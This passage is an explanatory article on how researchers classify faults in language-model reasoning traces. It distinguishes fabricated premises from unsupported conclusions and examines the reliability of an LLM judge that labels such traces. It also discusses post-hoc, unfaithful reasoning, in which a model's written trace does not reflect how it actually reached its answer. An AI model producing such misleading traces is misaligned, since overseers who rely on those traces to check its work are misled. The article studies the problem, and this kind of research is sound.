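# Fabricated premises and unsupported conclusions in language model reasoning

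## What is the difference between a fabricated premise and an unsupported conclusion?

Large language models often write out their reasoning before they answer a question. People read this text, called the chain of thought or reasoning trace, to check the answer and to find out how the model reached it. This reasoning can fail in two ways. A model can state something false and argue correctly from it, or it can state only truths and give an answer that does not follow from them. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) calls the first failure confabulation and the second non-entailment.

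Suppose a model has to decide whether the sentence "LeBron James shot a free throw" is plausible. If it writes that James plays basketball, that free throws are part of basketball, and that the sentence is therefore plausible, its reasoning is sound. If it writes the same two true statements but concludes that the sentence is implausible, the conclusion is unsupported, because the statements support the opposite answer. If it writes that James plays soccer, that free throws are part of basketball, and that the sentence is therefore implausible, the conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise is fabricated. A trace can also contain both errors and still reach the right answer, as when the model writes that James plays soccer and that free throws are part of basketball, but concludes that the sentence is plausible.

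The statements about James's sport and about free throws are premises because they serve as support for the answer. A false statement that nothing else in the trace depends on is an error, but not a false premise. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), a study of how the steps of a trace depend on one another, found that most erroneous steps played no part in deriving the final answer. How finely to divide a trace into premises is partly a matter of choice. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) treats a trace as a sequence of claims, each of which can be anything from one short sentence to a whole theorem.

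The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid when its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false, and as sound when it is valid and its premises are also true. A valid argument can therefore have false premises. For example, "all toasters are made of gold" and "everything made of gold is a time machine" are both false, but together they entail that all toasters are time machines. In a confabulated trace, the conclusion likewise follows from false premises.

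Cox and colleagues put the two halves of soundness to each trace separately, which gives four cells:

| | The answer follows from the premises | The answer does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| All premises are true | Sound reasoning (James plays basketball, so the sentence is plausible) | Non-entailment (James plays basketball, so the sentence is implausible) |
| At least one premise is false | Confabulation (James plays soccer, so the sentence is implausible) | Mixed failure (James plays soccer, so the sentence is plausible) |

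They call the bottom-right cell "hallucination", but "mixed failure" is a safer name because "hallucination" already has too many meanings. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, surveyed the criteria that researchers apply to traces and found that "hallucination" most commonly covers both nonsense and departures from a source text, while some authors use it only for the departures.

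Even the faultless trace about James is invalid by the strict definition, because its two premises could be true and the sentence still be implausible. The reader has to add an unstated rule, such as "a player can plausibly do what his sport involves". Some logicians would say the same of "Juan is a bachelor, therefore he is not married", which seems valid but on their view needs the premise that all bachelors are unmarried. Cox and colleagues do not require such premises to be stated. Their grader, a language model, has to decide whether the answer logically follows from the stated premises if those are true, and for a question about sport this can only mean that it follows in the everyday sense.

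### Why a wrong answer always has a fault behind it

Premises entail an answer when no possible situation has all the premises true and the answer false. The actual world is a possible situation, so if the premises are true and entail the answer, the answer must be true. Therefore, if the answer is false, either at least one premise is false, or the premises do not entail the answer, or both.

An open logic textbook from the CAUL OER Collective notes that the truth or falsity of an argument's premises and conclusion usually doesn't show whether the argument is valid. The exception is that an argument with true premises and a false conclusion must be invalid. So if a model's answer is known to be wrong and every premise is true, the failure is non-entailment, and there is no need to inspect the inference. If the inference is valid, at least one premise is false, though this doesn't show which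 one.

The proof covers only strict entailment. In the everyday sense of "follows", a conclusion can follow from true premises and still be wrong. Suppose a model is asked whether it is plausible that Michael Jordan struck out. It may write that Jordan is a basketball player, that striking out belongs to baseball, and that the sentence is therefore implausible. Both premises are true and most readers would accept the step, but Jordan played minor-league baseball in 1994, so the answer is wrong. The error is the unstated assumption that athletes play only one sport, which a grader who looks only at the written premises can miss. Cox and colleagues graded only traces that ended in a wrong answer, so their sound cell should have been empty, but in a sample of 200 traces the grader put five there. They treat these as grading mistakes. Most of them probably are, but a grader with a loose standard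 of "follows" could also put traces there without making a mistake.

A right answer does not guarantee sound reasoning. A trace might contain the false claims that James plays hockey and that free throws are part of hockey, and still end with the correct conclusion that the sentence is plausible. This is confabulation. Another trace might end with the same conclusion after two true premises, that James is tall and that free throws are part of basketball. This is non-entailment, because his height has no bearing on whether the sentence is plausible. The soccer trace that ends in "plausible" has both faults, but they cancel out and the answer is right.

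Lee and Hockenmaier cite ProcessBench, a 2024 test set of mathematical solutions, where 51.8% of correct answers to olympiad-level problems had invalid traces. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) used grade-school mathematics, where every trace can be verified, and varied the number of operations a problem needs. Invalid traces accompanied 0.5% of correct answers at 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23, and doubling the training did not change the pattern. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of the correct answers from three models of seven or eight billion parameters. But "flawed" there means a score below 0.8 on the paper's own scale, and the models are small and old.

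None of these figures shows how many of the bad traces started from a falsehood and how many drew a bad inference. Lee and Hockenmaier observe that in mathematics, "validity" often simply means that a step is correct, so a multiplication error makes a step invalid just as a non sequitur does.

### True, valid, faithful

True premises and a valid conclusion are properties of the written reasoning. Many people who read traces want to know whether that reasoning describes what the model did, which is a separate question. Cox and colleagues call a trace faithful when its reasoning reflects the process that led to the answer.

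Validity, truth and faithfulness each need a different kind of evidence. To judge validity, a reader needs only the trace and some competence in reasoning. To judge truth, the reader also needs something to check the premises against, which is not always the real world. In a logic puzzle about three birds on a branch, the reader checks a premise about the wren's position against the puzzle. Lee and Hockenmaier use the term groundedness for agreement with the query, meaning the question and any documents supplied with it. Faithfulness is harder to judge because the trace may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Researchers have to examine the model's internal activations, or change the trace and see whether the answer changes.

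A sound trace can be unfaithful. Suppose a model's answer was already fixed as "plausible" before it wrote anything about LeBron James, and would have been the same whatever it wrote. The trace is true and its argument is good, but it doesn't explain where the answer came from. Cox and colleagues call this post-hoc reasoning. A confabulated trace can also be faithful: if the model's internal computation did use the mistaken idea that James plays soccer, the trace describes that computation accurately.

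Unfaithfulness can be the better outcome. Cox and colleagues describe a model that receives a question it can answer immediately, then a draft of its reasoning with a mistake planted in it. The model can follow the draft to a wrong answer, or ignore the draft and give the right answer it would have given anyway. The second reply is unfaithful, because its answer neither follows from the written reasoning nor was produced by it, but most users would prefer it because the answer is right.

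Lee and Hockenmaier found that "faithfulness" most often means consistency with the query and with earlier steps, which combines groundedness and validity. Only some authors use it to mean that a trace matches the model's internal process. Below, it always has this second meaning.

### What else "confabulation" means

Psychiatrists used the word "confabulation" long before anyone applied it to software. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) describes confabulations as false memories that fill gaps in real ones, most often in people with severe memory impairment from conditions such as dementia or Korsakoff's syndrome. The patients usually believe what they say, which is why confabulation is called "honest lying". De Boer and colleagues say that a language model behaves similarly when it fills a gap in its information with something plausible, but they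 stress that the mechanisms are fundamentally different.

The clinical term "confabulation" became popular in AI largely as a correction to "hallucination". Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, objected that a hallucination is a sensory experience with no external cause, and that language models have no sensory experiences. They conceded that "confabulation", which doesn't imply such experiences, is less familiar and less evocative. But according to *Confabulation* (2024), researchers on language models commonly use the two words interchangeably. Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2025), in *ReFACT*, apply "scientific confabulation" to fluent, plausible scientific text that is factually wrong. To build their test set, they had a model corrupt correct answers from a science forum, for instance by replacing "DNA" with "RNA". Neither usage requires any conclusion to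 follow from the false statement.

Two further definitions, both of "confabulation", nearly contradict each other. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines a confabulation as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked several times about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses the word only for a confident error that no paraphrase, change of instruction or change in the sampling settings corrects. The wrong answers about sotorasib don't meet this definition, because the model sometimes gets the question right. Kim and colleagues would call such an error a "semantic illusion",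 since the knowledge is evidently accessible. Yarin Gal of the University of Oxford is an author of both papers.

In a newer use of the word, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, call a step confabulated when it barely changes the model's internal commitment to its answer, even if the step is true and valid. They offer the word only as a descriptive label for a pattern in timing.

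From here on, "confabulation" means, as in the table, reasoning in which at least one premise is false and the answer follows from the premises as stated. The term applies whether or not the error persists after rephrasing, and even if the answer is correct.

Even in this narrow sense, "confabulation" suggests a motive, and "fabricated" suggests one more strongly. According to *Confabulation*, some writers came to prefer the clinical term because it does not accuse a model of malicious invention. Cox and colleagues partly restore that accusation by writing in their table that a confabulating model "fabricates facts to support" its answer and that, in non-entailment, the model "ignores correct reasoning". They had some grounds for this, since they were altering models' internal activations to push them toward wrong answers and knew which answer each false premise suited. But their grader filled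 in two yes-or-no fields, one for false premises and one for whether the answer follows, and neither records why the model made the error.

The label "confabulation" therefore covers claims with very different origins. One model might say that James plays soccer because it learned this from bad training data, and another because the claim suits an answer it has already chosen. Both would count as confabulation, and their traces could match word for word. De Boer and colleagues would exclude the first model because they consider it merely misinformed.

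## When is it unclear which failure a trace contains?

To put a trace in one of the four cells, a reader has to decide which statements are premises, whether they are true, and whether the answer follows from them. Careful readers often disagree. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, collected five people's labels for each step of about 1,200 traces that language models wrote in answer to questions about general knowledge, sport and rough estimates. 18% of the traces had at least one step on which no three of the five people agreed. Vague instructions explain some of these disputes, but many traces fit the definitions of more than one cell.

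### Unstated premises

Adding one sentence can turn a non-entailment into a confabulation. In a trace from Cox and colleagues, a model must judge whether the statement "Limes is the cheapest" is plausible, given a fruit stand where limes are the cheapest fruit and papayas cost more than limes. The model repeats both facts correctly but answers that the statement is implausible. Cox and colleagues' language-model judge labelled this a non-entailment. If the trace also included the premise "if limes are the cheapest and papayas cost more, then it is implausible that limes are the cheapest", the answer would follow, but the trace would be a confabulation because that premise is false.

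The same move works on any trace with stated premises P and answer A. Adding the premise "if P then A" makes the argument valid, however bad the original step was. If P is true and A is false, the added premise is false, so every wrong answer drawn from true premises becomes a valid argument with a false premise, and the non-entailment cell is empty. If P and A are both true, the added premise is also true, because in elementary logic "if P then A" is false only when P is true and A is false. The earlier trace that went from James's height to the plausibility of his free throw has true premises and a true answer, so adding the premise makes its bad argument sound.

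The natural reply is that graders should count only written premises. The added sentence would repair any argument, so we learn nothing from it about the one the model gave. No one reading the lime trace would guess that the model was relying on such a rule. If graders keep to the text, they also work from the same premises and can still distinguish a fabricated premise from an unsupported conclusion.

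People seldom write down everything an argument needs. Logicians call an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion an enthymeme, and *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) describes enthymemes as the normal form of argument in real text and dialogue. A grader who requires strict entailment and supplies no missing premises will reject almost every trace. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, measured this with a program that translates each step into formal logic and checks whether it follows from what came before. If it doesn't, a language model looks for a missing premise in the question, any accompanying documents, or common sense. On puzzles built from small sets of facts and rules, 45.2% of traces passed when the program could supply premises and 3.3% when it could not. The figures were 25.3% and 2.9% for biomedical questions,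 and 15.2% and 0.6% for tax law questions. Yet between 76% and 81% of the answers in each set were correct. Some traces were rejected for other reasons, such as a step that the program could not translate, but the gap between the two pass rates mostly measures how much the traces left out.

A sensible compromise is to supply only the premises that any reader would take for granted. One of Feng and colleagues' examples moves from "Charlie was born in 2005" to "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023". The step needs the rule that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth, which no one would object to adding. Other cases are harder. Lee and Hockenmaier mention the statement "A part of something is present in that something", which one group of researchers marked as a necessary step in a science explanation and another marked as unnecessary.

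The unstated premise a reader supplies can also change which failure the trace appears to contain. In a biomedical trace, a model wrote that connexin hemichannels (channels in cell membranes) let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons, a unit of molecular mass, and concluded that large therapeutic molecules can pass. Feng and colleagues' program supplied the premise that all such molecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons, and reported a contradiction. A reader who supplied no premise would see only a conclusion that doesn't follow, while one who assumed that these molecules are light enough to pass would see a valid argument that rests on a doubtful claim.

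The failure can be unclear when a word in the trace has two meanings. In an early experiment, researchers steered a model toward wrong answers and asked it whether "Amari Cooper scored a penalty kick" is plausible. The model wrote that Cooper is a football player, that penalty kicks are part of soccer, and that the sentence is therefore plausible. Cooper plays American football. If "football" means American football, both premises are true but the answer doesn't follow. GPT-4, the judge in that experiment, labelled the trace this way. If "football" means soccer, as it does in most of the world, the first premise is false and the answer follows, so the trace is a confabulation.

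A judge who assesses truth and inference separately could even read the word differently each time. Using the American sense for truth and the British sense for inference, the judge would find the trace sound, but swapping the senses would make it a mixed failure. The trace doesn't show which sense the model was using, or whether it used one consistently. Such cases are not rare. Jacovi and colleagues examined 52 steps whose logic their annotators could not agree on, and found an unclear reference or standard in 31% of them.

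### Premise or intermediate conclusion?

Most traces contain statements that are both the conclusion of one step and a premise of the next, so a mistake in such a statement can count as either failure.

Cox and colleagues give the example of a question about three golfers, in which Mya finished below Ada and Mel finished above Ada, so Mel came first. The model had to say whether "Ada finished first" is plausible. It wrote that Mel finished above Ada, "which means Ada finished above Mel", and concluded that Ada had beaten both of the others and that the statement was plausible. The judge recorded a false premise and a conclusion that follows, which makes the trace a confabulation. But as Cox and colleagues paraphrase it, the judge's explanation is that the model "incorrectly infers" the false statement from the true one, which describes an invalid inference.

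The label depends on which statements count as premises. If the premise is that Ada beat both of the others, the answer follows validly from a false premise. If the premises are the two facts in the question, they are true but don't entail the answer, so the failure is non-entailment. If every statement is a premise, the premises include both "Mel finished above Ada" and "Ada finished above Mel", which contradict each other. Contradictory premises strictly entail everything, so they entail both that Ada finished first and that she did not.

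Another trace from the same model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, shows that a small difference in what the model writes can change the label. The question describes a sports car that is older than a jeep, which is older than a wagon. The model correctly worked out that the sports car is older than the wagon, then answered that "A sports car is the newest" is plausible. The judge labelled this non-entailment. The model reversed an ordering in both traces, but only in the golfers trace did it write the reversed ordering down before answering. Had it added "so the sports car is newer than the other two", the cars trace would also have had a false premise and a valid last step.

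The step-by-step description is better for finding the mistake. It shows that the model copied the golfers' results correctly and went wrong in reversing one of them, while "false premise" might suggest that it had misread the question. But a step-by-step grader needs a rule for dividing the text into steps. Jacovi and colleagues treated each sentence as one step, and in the golfers trace a single sentence contains both the true statement and the bad inference from it. Their annotators also had trouble judging steps that came after a mistake, and an invalid inference in an earlier step contributed to 29% of the disputes about logic.

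Even a plainly false statement can be either kind of error. Lee and Hockenmaier's example is the claim that Albert Einstein died in 1965. If the question includes his year of death, 1955, the model has misreported what it was given. If the model has just written that he was born in 1879 and died at 76, it has drawn a wrong conclusion from true premises.

### Misreporting the question and misstating the world

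A false premise can misstate the question or a fact about the world, as when a model writes that LeBron James plays soccer. The four-cell table does not distinguish between these errors, but some researchers do.

Mondorf and Plank (2024), in *Liar, Liar, Logical Mire*, tested models on puzzles about an island of knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In one puzzle, a character, Pinky, says that Greeny is a knight and Bluey is a knave. A model might misquote this as Bluey saying that Pinky and Greeny are both knaves. Mondorf and Plank call this error "false statement reproduction" and distinguish it from "unjustified conclusion", where a model labels someone a knave without giving a reason. The distinction is useful because a reader can catch a misquotation by checking the question, without outside knowledge.

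Mondorf and Plank call another of their categories "assuming statements to be true", in which some models concluded that Greeny is a knight simply because Pinky had said so. Either the model relied on the false, unstated premise that Pinky tells the truth, or it made an invalid inference from what Pinky said to what is true. The category's name suggests the first description, but the written text is compatible with both.

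Mondorf and Plank's two annotators found some of these categories much harder to apply than others. Their agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For unjustified conclusions, kappa was 0.72 on the traces of Llama 3 8B, 0.22 on those of the larger Llama 3 70B, and −0.04 when the larger model was given worked examples. For misquotations, kappa was 0.49 with the smaller model and −0.01 with the larger one. Kappa can be low simply because an error is rare, so these figures don't prove that the categories are unusable.

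A model can also copy a question accurately but misdescribe what it shows. Cox and colleagues asked a model about three birds on a branch, with a wren to the left of a quail and a cardinal to the left of the wren. The model repeated each fact and commented that it "tells us about the relative positions of the cardinal and quail". It then rejected the true statement that the wren is second from the left. The judge found a false premise because the fact about the wren and the quail, taken alone, doesn't establish where the cardinal is. The judge also found that the answer didn't follow, which made the trace a mixed failure. But the two facts together place the cardinal to the left of the quail, so a generous reader could accept the comments as true, leaving non-entailment as the only failure.

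### Value judgements

It is harder to tell whether a premise is true when it concerns right and wrong. One of Cox and colleagues' tasks asks whether an action is appropriate. For "telling on people", a steered model wrote that this is also known as whistleblowing, that people generally see it as commendable because it protects others and maintains integrity, and that it is not considered inappropriate. The model answered that the action is appropriate, but the dataset labels it inappropriate.

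The judge labelled the trace a confabulation on the grounds that whistleblowing means reporting serious wrongdoing, while telling on someone often means tattling about small matters. The distinction is reasonable, but the model's reading is also possible, since a child who tells a teacher about a violent classmate is telling on someone too. The model's other claims need different evidence. A survey could show whether people generally approve of telling on others, but not whether they are right to approve.

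In such a case the judge's diagnosis depends largely on the answer key. If the answer in the key is "inappropriate" and the judge agrees that the model's answer follows from its premises, then some premise must be false, by the proof given earlier. The judge had the correct answer, so it had reason to look for a false premise, and the equation with whistleblowing was the easiest to fault. If the key had contained the opposite answer, the judge might well have accepted the same trace as sound.

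The premise "It is not considered inappropriate" in the trace also nearly restates the answer. A premise that restates the answer always entails it, so a circular argument for a wrong answer always counts as confabulation, even though the model has offered no real support that a reader could check.

### True but irrelevant statements

A trace can also consist of true statements that have little to do with the answer. In an example from Jacovi and colleagues, a model is asked whether a black widow would have use for peaches. It writes that a black widow is a spider and that peaches are a fruit, then concludes that a black widow would have use for them. They mark the last step as a logic error, and in the four-cell table the trace is a non-entailment. But it resembles a confabulation in that the two facts make an unsupported answer look supported. A reader who supplies a missing premise could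 also reach either of the other verdicts. "Spiders eat fruit" would be a false premise, but "ripe fruit attracts the insects that spiders eat" is true and gives the answer some support.

Under Jacovi and colleagues' rule, an irrelevant step does not make a trace incorrect. Their test of relevance was generous. A step passed if its information might help answer the question, and 98.6% of steps in the traces with adequate agreement passed. Even so, disputes about relevance contributed to 23% of the disagreements over logic.

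Irrelevant statements cause more trouble when they are false. In a puzzle that Feng and colleagues used, a model had to work out whether a mouse visits a rabbit. The mouse eats the tiger, and three rules lead from there to the right answer: if the mouse eats the tiger, the tiger visits the mouse; if anything visits the mouse, the mouse is big; and big things visit the rabbit. The model applied all three correctly. It also wrote that no other eating relationships exist, although in the puzzle the rabbit eats the dog. The program rejected the trace because of this remark.

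The derivation does not depend on the remark, so the trace is sound under the definition of a premise used here. Cox and colleagues give their judge a broader instruction, to look for any factually incorrect statement in the reasoning. A judge that followed it literally would have to label this correct derivation a confabulation. If the answer did not follow, the same false remark would change the label from non-entailment to mixed failure.

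### Probable inferences

In another example from Jacovi and colleagues, the question is whether more people visit Taco Bell than Roy Rogers each year. The model writes that Taco Bell has thousands of locations and Roy Rogers fewer than 500, and concludes that Taco Bell gets more visitors. Jacovi and colleagues mark this trace as correct, but the conclusion is only probable, since a small chain could have much busier restaurants.

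Researchers use at least three standards for whether a step follows. The strictest is entailment. A looser one asks whether the premises make the conclusion probable. Lee and Hockenmaier note that some studies ask only that a step not contradict the earlier ones. The three standards give different verdicts on traces already described:

| Trace | Do the premises entail the answer? | Do they make it probable? | Is it consistent with them? |
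|---|---|---|---|
| Taco Bell has far more locations, so it has more visitors | No | Yes | Yes |
| A black widow is a spider and peaches are fruit, so it has use for peaches | No | No | Yes |
| Limes are the cheapest, so "Limes is the cheapest" is implausible | No | No | No |

A single study can mix these standards. Jacovi and colleagues define a correct logical step as one that a reader can infer from the previous steps. But their questionnaire asks whether the inference is "consistent with the previous steps" and offers "correct inference" and "incorrect inference" as answers. An annotator who took that question literally would accept the black widow trace.

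Cautious wording can also get a trace rejected or change which failure it contains. In a tax-law trace, a model noted that "there might be jurisdictional implications" because an employer was American. Feng and colleagues' program could not express this possibility in its logic and rejected the trace, then accepted it once the model had removed the unnecessary remark. In another example, the premise "James plays soccer" is false but supports the answer that his free throw is implausible. Changing it to "James might play soccer" makes it harder to call false, but it no longer supports so definite an answer, so the confabulation becomes a non-entailment.

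### What a labelling scheme has to settle in advance

Before anyone grades a trace, a labelling scheme has to settle four matters:

1. **The unit.** Graders need to know whether to judge the whole trace or each step, how to divide the text, and whether a statement that the model derived along the way counts as a premise.
2. **The treatment of gaps.** The scheme has to say which unstated premises a grader may supply, and how to read an ambiguous word.
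3. **The standard of truth.** A premise might have to agree with the question, a named source or the world. The scheme also needs a rule for contested values and for false statements on which nothing depends.
4. **The standard of "follows".** The answer might have to be entailed, probable or merely consistent with the premises.

Three of the schemes described above settle these matters differently:

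| | Cox and colleagues | Jacovi and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | The whole trace | Each sentence | Each step |
| Gaps | Left to the judge | Left to annotators' background knowledge | A model supplies missing premises |
| Truth | No factually incorrect statements | Support from Wikipedia passages | Support from the question, documents or common sense |
| "Follows" | The answer logically follows if the statements are true | A reader can infer the step from earlier ones | Strict entailment, checked by a program |

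The choices also affect one another. Strict entailment is workable only if graders may fill gaps, as the pass rates of 45.2% and 3.3% show. But graders who may fill gaps freely and also accept probable inferences can excuse almost any bad step. Counts of confabulations from different schemes are therefore not comparable, even when the schemes use the same words for the two failures.

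## How does a language-model judge sort whole traces?

Reading traces by hand is slow, so researchers often prompt a second language model, known as a judge, to label them. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), the study of post-hoc reasoning introduced earlier under another title, describes the judge that labeled the traces about golfers, limes and birds. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, graded only traces in which the researchers had steered a model from a right answer to a wrong one.

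### Two verdicts and a rule

Each trace goes through four steps:

1. The researchers give the judge an instruction and four pieces of text: the original question, the correct answer, the model's wrong answer and the model's full response.
2. The judge returns true or false for whether the response contains any false premises, and explains the verdict.
3. The judge returns true or false for whether the model's answer follows from the stated premises, assuming that they are true, and explains that verdict too.
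4. A fixed rule turns the two verdicts into a label, which is the matching cell of the four-cell table.

In the limes trace, Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, restated while being steered that limes are the cheapest fruit and that papayas cost more, then answered that "Limes is the cheapest" is implausible. The judge found no false premise, because the model had restated the facts accurately, but found that the answer didn't follow, because the premises support the opposite answer. The rule therefore labels the trace as non-entailment.

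A judge could misclassify even this trace. The response ends with the false statement that the sentence is implausible. A judge that searched the full response for false statements could count this one as a false premise and label the trace a mixed failure. GPT-5-mini avoided this mistake with the limes, but nothing in the published description of its prompt rules it out.

An earlier version of the judge, which used GPT-4, had some protection against this. It was prompted to split the trace into premises and a conclusion before grading either. It then marked the premises "all true" or "any false", and the conclusion as entailed or not. A wrong answer that has been labeled the conclusion can't also count as a false premise, but the judge has to decide where the premises stop. In the golfers trace, the claim that Ada finished above both of the others could be counted as a premise or as part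 of the conclusion. GPT-5-mini has to make the same decision, but its two verdicts don't show which claims it treated as premises.

Computing the label from two verdicts means the judge never has to choose between the words "confabulation" and "non-entailment", so its labels don't depend on which of the many meanings of "confabulation" it picked up in training. Anyone who doubts a label can also see which verdict produced it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) divides a judge's reliability into several separate properties, one of which, "protocol auditability", includes a record of intermediate verdicts.

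The explanations are less informative than they look. Each comes after its verdict in the list of fields, so if the judge fills in the fields in order, it writes the verdict before the explanation. GPT-5-mini can reason before it writes any output, but its explanation may still justify the verdict rather than record how the model reached it. The same doubt led Cox and his co-authors to study reasoning traces.

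The judge must also choose between the same options for both verdicts when a trace contains no recognisable argument. One question asked whether "wishing that you were disabled" is appropriate. Under strong steering, Qwen 2.5 3B produced repetitive text about a "choyevness" in the phrase and answered yes. The judge found false premises and an answer that didn't follow, so this trace counts as a mixed failure. The trace that calls LeBron James a soccer player and then accepts his free throw gets the same label, although a reader could point to its two errors.

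### Grading the same traces twice

Cox and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini at its default settings, under which the same prompt can produce different verdicts. To find out how much the verdicts varied, they drew 200 graded traces at random and had the judge grade them again. The two runs agreed about false premises on 92.0% of traces and about whether the answer follows on 89.5%. The final label stays the same only if both verdicts do, and it did so on 81.5% of traces. The full results were:

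| Label in the first run | Sound in the second run | Non-entailment | Confabulation | Mixed failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Non-entailment | 0 | 29 | 0 | 11 | 40 |
| Confabulation | 0 | 0 | 34 | 13 | 47 |
| Mixed failure | 0 | 4 | 6 | 98 | 108 |
| Total | 2 | 35 | 41 | 122 | 200 |

Some of this agreement is due to chance. If a judge finds a false premise in most traces, two runs will often agree even when their verdicts have nothing to do with each other. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, recommend reporting Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

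κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each verdict occurs. Cox and his co-authors don't report kappa, but it can be calculated from their counts. The judge found a false premise in 155 of the 200 traces in the first run and in 163 in the second. If the verdicts in the two runs were unrelated, they would be expected to agree on (0.775 × 0.815) + (0.225 × 0.185), or 67.3%, of traces. Kappa for false premises is therefore (0.920 − 0.673) / (1 − 0.673), or about 0.76. The same calculation gives 0.71 for whether the answer follows and 0.68 for the final label. These values are fairly high, but they measure one judge's agreement with itself, so they aren't comparable with kappas between two people.

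The label changed on 37 traces, but no trace moved between confabulation and non-entailment. This is weak evidence that the judge can tell the two failures apart, because a trace moves between them only if the verdicts on its premises and its inference both change. Across the whole sample, the verdict on premises changed 16 times and the verdict on the inference 21 times. If those changes were independent, we would expect both verdicts to change on only about 1.7 traces in 200, so it is unsurprising that there were none.

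Most of the traces that changed label moved into the mixed cell, which gained 24 (11 from non-entailment and 13 from confabulation) and lost 10. The other three changes were traces that the judge had first called sound. In all 87 cases where the judge found exactly one fault in the first run, it found that fault again in the second. In 24 of them, it also found fault with the other half of the argument, which it had first accepted. So a label of "confabulation" is better evidence that the judge will find a false premise than that it will accept the inference. The perfect repeat rate is less impressive because the judge had the correct answer in its prompt, and withdrawing the only fault it had found would have meant calling a wrong answer sound.

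Cox and colleagues report a consistency of 82.9% for confabulation and the same for non-entailment. These figures start from the second run: of the 41 traces labelled confabulation the second time, 34 had received that label the first time. But the paper's main results are first-run labels, and a reader will want to know how likely such a label is to survive a repeat. The percentages in the last column below come from the paper's counts, by arithmetic:

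| Label | Consistency as reported, starting from the second run | Consistency starting from the first run |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 100.0% (2 of 2) | 40.0% (2 of 5) |
| Non-entailment | 82.9% (29 of 35) | 72.5% (29 of 40) |
| Confabulation | 82.9% (34 of 41) | 72.3% (34 of 47) |
| Mixed failure | 80.3% (98 of 122) | 90.7% (98 of 108) |

More than a quarter of the labels for the two pure failures were therefore not confirmed. The samples are small, so each of the two figures near 72% could be off by 13 or 14 percentage points in either direction.

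The columns differ because the judge found more faults in the second run. Of the 37 changed verdicts, 27 added a fault and 10 removed one. If the two runs were interchangeable, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. It could still be chance, since the retest wasn't designed to look for drift and anyone who searches a table for patterns will find some. But Norman and colleagues warn that providers update the models they host, sometimes silently, and a change to GPT-5-mini between the runs could have had this effect. The ratio between the two pure failures barely changed, from 47 confabulations and 40 non-entailments to 41 and 35, so comparing them is probably safer than relying on either count.

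### Errors that a repeat does not catch

A judge can make the same mistake every time, so consistent labels are not necessarily correct. None of the wrong-answer traces in the retest can be sound in the strict sense, yet GPT-5-mini labelled five of them sound in the first run and two in the second. Both of the second-run traces were among the original five, so the sound label has a reported consistency of 100%. This is the highest consistency in the study, although sound is the only label that must be wrong for these traces.

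The sound labels are recognizable as errors because the answer key shows that these traces reached wrong answers, which sound reasoning can't do. A trace gets this label if the judge misses the only false premise in a confabulation or the bad inference in a non-entailment. The answer key doesn't expose other mistakes, such as adding a second fault that isn't there or missing one of the two faults in a mixed failure, because the trace is still in a cell where a wrong answer is possible. The share of sound labels, 2.5% in the first run and 1.0% in the second, is therefore closer to a minimum for the judge's error rate than an estimate of it. The share may be low partly because the prompt tells the judge that the answer is wrong.

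The paper reports no human labels, so it doesn't show how often a careful reader would agree with either verdict. It prints six randomly chosen traces and paraphrases the judge's explanations. At least two of the judge's labels, on the traces about birds and whistleblowing, are open to dispute, as described above. Six traces are too few to estimate the judge's error rate, but they give no reason to think it is negligible.

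Studies of judges on other tasks have found that a judge can be highly repeatable without being accurate. Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 models, mostly on which of two responses was better. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge they tested, with a score of 0.992 out of 1. But when they showed it each pair in both orders, it chose the response in one position about 69% of the time, whereas an unbiased judge would have chosen each position equally often. On a set of questions with objectively correct answers, its kappa against the correct labels was 0.289. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), which compared judges with human raters, also warns that a highly stable judge can show limited agreement with people.

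A judge that labels one trace at a time can't favour whichever response comes first. It can have other consistent biases, such as counting the wrong answer as a false premise or treating any clumsy sentence as false. Taking the majority verdict from several runs of the same judge would reduce random variation but not these biases.

Checking a verdict with a different judge is a harder test than running the same judge again. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a judge repeated its own verdict 86% of the time, at a setting that makes its output fairly random, while different judges agreed with one another only 76% of the time. Those percentages aren't comparable with the 81.5% for GPT-5-mini, which had four labels to choose from. But they suggest that the choice of judge can affect a verdict more than random variation between runs does, and the 200-trace retest used only one judge. Even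 agreement between two judges is limited evidence if both learned the same habits, so *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* measures how correlated the errors of different judges are.

### How to build a better test

There is no set of human-labelled traces to check the judge against. To create one, at least two annotators would answer the same two questions as the judge without seeing its verdicts, using written rules about what counts as a premise, which gaps to fill and what "follows" means. How often the annotators agreed with each other would show how much agreement we could reasonably expect between them and the judge.

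Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to use such labels. Their method needs two rates, and for the question about false premises these would be:

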